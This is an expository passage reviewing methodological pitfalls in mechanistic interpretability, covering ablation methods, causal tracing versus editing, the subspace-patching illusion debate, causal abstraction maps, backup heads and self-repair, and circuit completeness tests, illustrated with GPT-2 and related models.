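A perfect circuit scores 1. One circuit of 65 SAE latents scored 3.48, and another, with 155 latents for a related type of sentence, scored 0.20, so the first was further off. Hanna and Mueller take both scores as signs that they missed important latents, and they note that getting close to 1 requires many hundreds of latents. They therefore limit their conclusions to the most influential latents and don't claim to have found the whole mechanism.

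The method of averaging can also produce high scores. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's logit differences are 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 88%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 600%, gives 338%. Miller and colleagues found that the second calculation also gave substantially higher scores for the real IOI circuit. Scores on some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

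Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are less worried by extreme scores. In the circuits they studied, the worst scores tended to occur where the full model's effect was small, so a modest error became a huge percentage. This is a good explanation for the outliers in the IOI data but a less convincing one for the middle half of that data, because GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI sentences and its logit difference should rarely be close to zero.

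### Causal tracing of factual recall

The choice of corruption affected one of the best-known claims about where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. They then rerun it with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. Finally, they repeat the noisy run while restoring some of the stored activations, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

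Restoring the MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store the facts, and reported that successful edits at the same locations confirmed this.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, kept the procedure but replaced the noise with a different subject, such as "The Colosseum". They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

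Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. They checked this on the IOI task, where they knew what the heads should do. On normal sentences, the name mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. With noise added, the heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully repaired the output in the swapped run but repaired only about half of it in the noisy run.

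A simpler explanation for part of the gap in the factual recall results may be that swapping one landmark for another preserves what they have in common, such as being a famous building in a European city, while noise damages that information too. The swap therefore locates the information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Noise locates what the model knows about the Eiffel Tower in general, but its results also reflect any other damage it does.

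Two further choices had made the original picture look sharper:

- *Metric.* With swapped subjects, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so by logit difference the last token mattered less than the middle ones.
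- *Number of layers.* Restoring several layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Single layers showed only a weak peak.

These results narrow the claim about factual recall without refuting it. Zhang and Nanda say they don't consider the noise results illusory. In another model, GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. GPT-2 XL also averaged only 49% accuracy on the facts in their prompt pairs.

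On the IOI task, all the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, which supports the circuit. However, each setup missed some heads in the circuit. They found at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first two names. Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the probability of the right answer, "Mary", to 0.03, such a head can lower it by at most 0.03, and they missed one of the two negative name movers for this reason. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps over noise and logit difference over probability, though they tested no model larger than about 6 billion parameters.

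### An optimised replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm a model's performance. The replacement deletes the information the component carried, and it can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or give it contradictory signals. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model depends on the component.

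To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M_a(x), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M_a(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. They find a* by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average L than a*. Zeros and means are constants, and the average L for a randomly drawn value is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the average L for the best one.

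On the IOI task, optimal ablation of a typical component in GPT-2 small did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as substituting activations from random other prompts. If Li and Janson are right about the cause, most of the effect that researchers usually measure comes from spoofing.

The IOI circuit also fares better under optimal ablation. With this method, the best circuit of the same size that search algorithms found had only 29% less error than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. With the other methods, search algorithms found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since people who understood the mechanism chose the hand-built circuit. Their argument is partly circular, because they assume the circuit is right in order to validate a method for testing circuits.

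An optimised constant can also carry information about the task. Li and Janson fit it to the task's prompts, so it can supply anything those prompts have in common, including the signal that a name comes next. Like mean ablation, it therefore doesn't test that part of the behaviour.

They also repeated causal tracing with an optimised constant in place of the noisy subject. The constant removed more information than the noise had. It lowered the probability of the right answer from 30.6% on normal prompts to 8.7%, whereas noise lowered it to 12.3%. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token of the prompt then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2%. The constant therefore sharpened the peak in late attention layers, whereas swaps had flattened the peak in the MLPs.

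### Circuits that algorithms find

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, but researchers now mostly use algorithms that score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. Testing each connection separately would take too many runs, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from gradients. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the original and the corrupted input.

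Because these searches are automatic, researchers can repeat them and compare the results. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 0.33. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites work in which circuits with high overlap still differed in faithfulness.

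In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran such searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new samples from the same data, rephrased prompts, varied the strength of the noise and changed settings such as whether to average scores by mean or median. Almost all of these changes produced very different circuits. The gradient estimates accounted for only part of this instability. When the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it still varied widely between prompts.

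Better algorithms can remove part of this variation. Wu and colleagues replaced the scoring rule in EAP-IG with one that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. Circuits from different samples of the same data then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. The variation caused by rephrasing was harder to remove. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost nothing with each other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that averaging over many templates doesn't recover a single circuit for the task.

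Different circuits may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits under five input conditions and found structurally different ones, but the connections that appeared in at least three of the five preserved the shared computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) used software released by Miller and colleagues to vary seven analysis choices, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. These findings are compatible because the first paper changed the inputs and the second changed the method.

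*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports a result on verb agreement that held when the replacement values came from other inputs, but that the researchers could not confirm with zeros or means. But when they compared the methods directly, no difference between them remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zeros had reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 33% and 51%, which left little signal to detect. An effect that disappears under a second ablation may have been an artefact of the first, or the second may have been too destructive for the effect to show.

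One proposed remedy, *Certified Circuits* (2026), runs the circuit search on many altered copies of a dataset and keeps only the components that appear often enough. On image models, the results barely changed across 40 random seeds. However, the method is designed to produce stable results, and a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Whether a single correct circuit exists

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone can't determine the best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest evidence comes from tiny transformers whose weights are set by a compiler to run a known program. In one that computes the share of characters so far that are "x", a connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with zeros removes that information and breaks the program, so the connection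 belongs in the circuit under zero ablation. It doesn't belong if the replacement activations come from another input, because they carry the same positions and the program still works.

Earlier researchers tested three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the algorithms ablate with activations from other inputs, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues switched to a reference circuit that matched the algorithms' ablation method and had all three search for connections. All three recovered the circuit perfectly.

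This is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "no correct circuit exists". Which of the two circuits is correct depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. The original question didn't specify this, but once a researcher decides it, there is a right answer.

Some discrepancies come from error rather than from a difference in the question. A mean over seven prompts estimates the same quantity as a mean over a hundred, but less accurately. Spoofing is also an error if the aim is to measure how much information a component contributes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two replacements, zeros and activations from other inputs, "disagree completely about the same neurons". A disagreement like that could reflect two different questions or damage from one of the replacements, and researchers need further tests to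 find out which.

Some of the ambiguity is in the model itself. If two groups of neurons can each produce the answer, both pass the same sufficiency test, and no choice of ablation makes one of them the true circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that such alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer when it is high. It also describes earlier work in which researchers listed every candidate circuit in small networks and usually found several that reproduced the behaviour.

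Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard replacement for ablated activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends using mean activations because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a circuit is unlikely to pass by luck. The same circuits fall short on causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a component supposedly detects even numbers, its activation on one even number should work in place of its activation on another.

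Researchers can often run more than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. Some findings pass such a check easily. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Researchers ablated the heads they believed were responsible, using zeros, means and values specific to each prompt. With all three methods, the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

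## Ask whether an intervention worked for the stated reason

An intervention can change a model's output exactly as predicted, under several ablation methods, and still work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In that case, the explanation is wrong even though the measured effect is real.

### Patching along one direction

Researchers who suspect that a concept lies along one direction in a component's activations often patch only along that direction and leave the rest alone. For a direction v of length 1,

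patched = base + ((source − base) · v) v

where base is the activation in the run that the experimenter changes and source is the activation from the other run.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Consider a component with two coordinates. The first tracks a concept: it is 1 when Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 when John's does. No later component reads it. The second coordinate affects the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. Let the base be (1, 0), the source (−1, 0) and the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Then

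(source − base) · v = (−2, 0) · (1, 1)/√2 = −√2

patched = (1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The output changes because the second coordinate has moved from 0 to −1. Patching the first coordinate alone gives (−1, 0), as does copying the entire source activation, and neither changes the output. Patching the second coordinate alone also changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. The patch along v works only because it turns a difference in the first coordinate, which no later component uses, into a change in the second, which is normally constant. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that v encodes the order of the names and that the model uses it.

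MLP layers have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix compresses their activations into 768 numbers. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, therefore don't affect the layer's output. These directions make up the output matrix's nullspace.

### A direction in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads signal to the name mover heads whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups, but the researchers who found the circuit had seen no significant contribution from it.

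Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction for name order using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They ran it on this MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model prefer the wrong name. A 100% fall in the logit difference means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name.

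| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the nullspace part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, nullspace part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
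| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results match the two-coordinate example. The learned direction removes nearly half of the model's preference, but most of the effect disappears without the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from those used in training. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

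In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction passed the same tests. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So DAS can find a direction the model uses. Makelov and colleagues recommend running it on the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through there.

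### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the results are ordinary facts about how networks represent things, and that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations.

Wu and colleagues' counterexample uses a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Wu and colleagues removed the nullspace part of this direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output only to 1.8, whereas patching the third unit itself raises it to 5. By this test, the third unit's direction is illusory, even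 though it is obviously the correct one.

However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. When it is scaled to length 1, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Scaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make it larger. The test is still uninformative in the toy network, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 now passes as well. The network has only one output, so removing the nullspace part leaves the same line whatever direction the researcher starts with, and the example is too small to show whether the test works.

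Their more general point is better supported. Activations vary in many directions at once, including some the next layer ignores, so a direction the model really uses can have a nullspace component. A weaker effect after removing that component is therefore a warning sign of an illusion, but not proof.

Wu and colleagues also object to the metric. The intervention flipped 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example describes a model that was undecided to begin with, whereas GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. The intervention removes 46.7% of that difference, which leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this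 is a large effect for one component, since three like it would reliably change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' reply is most convincing on a second experiment, about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the other fact's answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work on any new pair.

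The two groups agree on most of the IOI data. When Wu and colleagues reran the experiment, patching the learned direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups still disagree about how to describe a direction that changes the output when patched, if patching the whole layer doesn't. In the two-coordinate example, the activation (1, 0) is the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½). One could say that both vectors carry the concept but push the output in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. The patch would then separate two real signals instead of activating a dormant one.

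Both descriptions fit the algebra, and Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the "true" explanation. They consider cancellation less likely because similar directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and also appear when the weights are random. These are good reasons to doubt that the layer 8 MLP handles name order in normal use. They don't rule out real cancellation elsewhere, since the IOI circuit includes heads that make the right answer less likely.

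### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

Meng and colleagues took successful edits in the middle-layer MLPs as confirmation that causal tracing had found where GPT models store facts. Their method, ROME, changes an MLP's output matrix W to W + abᵀ, choosing vectors a and b so that the model gives a new answer for one subject and otherwise changes as little as possible. But a successful edit at the predicted layer is good confirmation only if edits elsewhere work less well.

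Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each one they measured how much of the right answer's probability causal tracing restored at a given layer. They then used ROME at that layer to insert a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and calculated

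rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of it. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, layers with a strong tracing effect should have higher rewrite scores.

Larger tracing effects did not go with higher rewrite scores. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

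Those percentages overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation across most layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on a task built to resemble it, in which the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. The main result also held on a second dataset and in GPT-2 XL, though they tested no model larger than GPT-J.

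Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt (tracing) is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights can alter the answer (editing). Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer may override what several others contribute. If so, tracing may still correctly locate the information, but a successful edit does not confirm that it does.

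Makelov and colleagues add a possible mechanism. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction in the MLP's activations. When they removed the nullspace part of that direction, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never stored the true one. That may be fine for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but the edit's success then isn't evidence of where the original fact was stored.

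### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers sometimes claim that a network carries out a whole algorithm, with intermediate steps, rather than just identifying a single direction or location. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same answer as changing the matching activations in the network.

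In one standard task, a small network receives four items and must answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. A natural algorithm computes two variables, "left pair matches" and "right pair matches", then compares them. For the input A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is no. If a researcher replaces the left variable's value with its value from an input whose left pair doesn't match, both variables are now false and the algorithm's answer becomes yes. If the network computes the same variables, swapping the corresponding activations should also change its answer to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

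To find the right part of the activations, the researcher transforms them with an invertible map φ, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and transforms back with φ⁻¹. DAS restricts φ to rotations and trains it to make the network agree with the algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, and some networks appear to store variables in ways that a rotation cannot isolate.

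Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction the test is empty. If φ can be any invertible map, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations;
- every output is reachable from some activation in every layer;
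- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match up with the algorithm's variables.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input produces a different activation in a layer, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from its activation and calculate any variable from it. If every output is also reachable, the map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and choose an activation that makes the network output it.

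The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the IOI task. The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Flexible maps also matched the algorithm, though less closely, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

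On the task with four items, one of the original findings about DAS disappeared with flexible maps. With rotations, agreement dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables, but agreement was almost perfect in every layer when the maps were flexible. Agreement stayed near 50% for one algorithm, which just copies the first item before calculating the answer, with every map that Sutter and colleagues tried. They suspect that their maps were still not flexible enough to match this algorithm.

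### What restrictions on the map assume

Restricting the map makes the test informative again because it limits how much of the computation the map can do. The strictest version swaps individual neurons, which assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Rotations assume only that each variable has its own set of directions. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which begins to learn the IOI task around training step 3,000, agreement with the algorithm under linear maps rose along with the model's performance, while agreement under flexible maps was almost perfect from the start.

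This makes linear maps look like the better instrument, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps sometimes reached a higher accuracy than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Relying on linear maps is also circular, because when one fails, researchers can't tell whether the variable is absent or stored nonlinearly. They could instead limit the map's complexity, but they would have to decide how much to allow, a question that researchers who used probes never settled.

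Linear maps have the weakness that Makelov and colleagues found in single directions. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a network with an extra neuron that does not affect the network's behaviour on any input. A linear map can still combine that neuron with the direction that controls grammatical number into a single feature, at 45° to each.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) puts more weight on generalisation. It argues that a system implements an algorithm only if it can handle an open-ended range of inputs in the same way, and that the right restriction on the map may differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this emphasis. Their flexible maps worked on new test examples but failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, because the maps had learned something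 about particular names rather than a general rule for name order.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to matching interventions, a researcher can't tell from this alone where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, the researcher also has to assign each one its own separate block of the network.

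### Checks on the explanation

If a direction in an MLP has the predicted effect, a researcher can start by removing its nullspace part, scaling the remainder to length 1 and patching again. This is harder in the residual stream, because Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that all later components ignore. They instead split the direction using the 192 dimensions that the three name mover heads read, which was possible only because earlier work had identified those heads. For a less well-studied behaviour, the researcher first has to find which components read the signal.

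Researchers can then compare patching one direction with patching the whole component. If only the single-direction patch works, the direction may rely on a dormant route, or the component may contain signals that cancel each other. In either case, researchers shouldn't report that the component as a whole supplies the information.

Held-out inputs should differ in whatever the method could have memorised, such as the names in IOI sentences or the facts in an editing experiment. Testing on such inputs exposed the flexible maps. The misleading MLP direction still passed a test with new names and new templates, because a dormant route can work on every input. Repeating the search on a network with random weights would have raised doubts about both findings.

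The remaining step is to write down the conclusion's assumptions. Lin and Liu summarise the reason as "validation is not identification", meaning that a high score shows what changed after the intervention, but not why. The assumptions they list include that activation patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the search in causal abstraction finds real correspondences and not statistical artefacts. Once an assumption is stated, other researchers can test it. For example, the case for editing facts where causal tracing locates them depended on the assumption that edits work better at layers with stronger tracing effects. Hase and colleagues stated this assumption and could then check it on 652 facts.

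## Measure how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be right about every component it includes and still cover only part of what the model does. The gap is easy to miss because faithfulness scores are averages, which can stay high while a circuit fails on particular inputs. Some components also have no visible effect until others are removed, and researchers often don't report how much they left unexplained.

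### Backup heads

While mapping the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than the heads' role suggested, because other heads took over the copying.

After ablating the name movers, the researchers repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output. They kept the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. The other four resembled name movers less. For example, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

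Removing heads one at a time from the intact model hardly reveals these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that aren't name movers by the effect of removing each one. This ranking picked out the eight backups with an AUC of only 0.60, where chance is 0.5. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUC to 0.94, but this requires the researcher to have found the primary heads already.

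*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the problem in terms of logic gates. Backup paths typically form OR gates, while paths that perform different necessary functions tend to form AND gates. The paper recommends combining experiments that remove information with experiments that restore it, because neither kind finds every gate by itself.

### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation.

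Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it can react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers may use.

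After the researchers ablated an attention layer, later layers partly made up for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads:

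self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. If removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary training text, so it isn't limited to narrow tasks like IOI. It was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

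Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream gets larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain about 30% of the repair. A head can therefore look unimportant under ablation even if nothing else in the model does the same job.

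*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether the model is repairing anything when a head is removed. Suppose one head raises the score of a name and a second head lowers it in response. With the first head removed, the second lowers the score less, so the output changes less than expected even though no other head has taken over the first one's role. According to the paper, this opposition is already present in the intact model, and on the IOI task all seven heads that follow its proposed law are counterweights like the second head.

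Work on other models supports the idea that parts of a model normally oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. But it can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

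If the extra heads are spares, an account that omits them can still describe what happens on normal inputs. But if they are counterweights, they are active all the time, so an account that lists only the heads favouring the answer leaves out the heads that push against it.

### The completeness test

To check for missing components, Wang and colleagues proposed removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two:

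incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

C is the circuit, M is the full model, F is the average logit difference and K is any set of components in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the score should be small for every K.

If a model has two identical subcircuits and needs only one to produce the answer, an explanation that names only the first is perfectly faithful. But removing the first subcircuit from both the explanation and the model leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model still works using the second, so the incompleteness score is high.

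A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, and both gave low scores. They then built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that raised the score most. This search found sets with scores as high as 3.09. Removing those heads made the circuit differ from the model by 87% of the full model's logit difference, even though the intact circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. The sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

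"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so faithfulness alone would favour the circuit that leaves more out. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, from both the circuit and the model showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Choosing the heads by greedy search did not distinguish the two circuits, because it found similarly high incompleteness scores for both.

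The test also can't measure the importance of components that are left running throughout. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left all the MLPs running. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit's 87% therefore includes whatever the MLPs contribute, which the explanation doesn't cover.

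### When the formal scores mislead

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván show that the completeness score may not match the ordinary meaning of "complete". In one of their examples, node A does the task by itself. Of two other nodes, one always outputs +1 and the other always outputs −1. The model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel.

| Circuit | Does the task | Passes the completeness test |
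|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | No | No |
| A | Yes | Yes |

The middle circuit fails the test, but removing a component would make it "complete" and as small as possible. It fails because K can be the empty set, in which case the incompleteness score is the difference between the circuit and the full model. Any unfaithful circuit is therefore also incomplete, and the score doesn't show whether the circuit lacks a component or has a harmful extra one.

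Wang and colleagues also had a test for unnecessary components, called minimality, which checks each component individually. The first circuit in the table passes because removing either constant alone breaks it, even though both could be removed together without any loss.

Niels and Iván point out that a circuit must include every backup head to do well on completeness, and that this requirement is debatable. Whether it makes sense depends on what the explanation is for. A description of normal processing may not need heads that become important only after damage. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about them, because otherwise the behaviour may survive.

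### The worst inputs

A completeness test can still miss failures if F is averaged over many prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by searching for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. These were the IOI, Python documentation and greater-than circuits. The greater-than circuit helps GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

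For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement activations, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
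| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI pair, the input prompt describes Tiffany and Sean going to the house, where Sean gives someone a basketball. The full model strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three answers were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the replacement prompt. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, and its parameter name "file" carried over into the circuit's answers.

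These figures partly reflect a harsh choice of replacement prompts. The researchers who found the circuits had kept details such as the place and the object the same in both prompts, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let them differ. They defend this by noting that the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or object. When they matched the details, the mean dropped from 5.15 to 0.59 for IOI and from 2.09 to 0.08 for greater-than. An answer like "them" is also weak evidence against the IOI circuit, because that circuit is scored only on the choice between two names.

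But bad cases remained after matching, and the low average hid them almost completely. The worst IOI pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On the worst inputs, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or output a name from the replacement prompt, so it failed at the choice it was supposed to explain.

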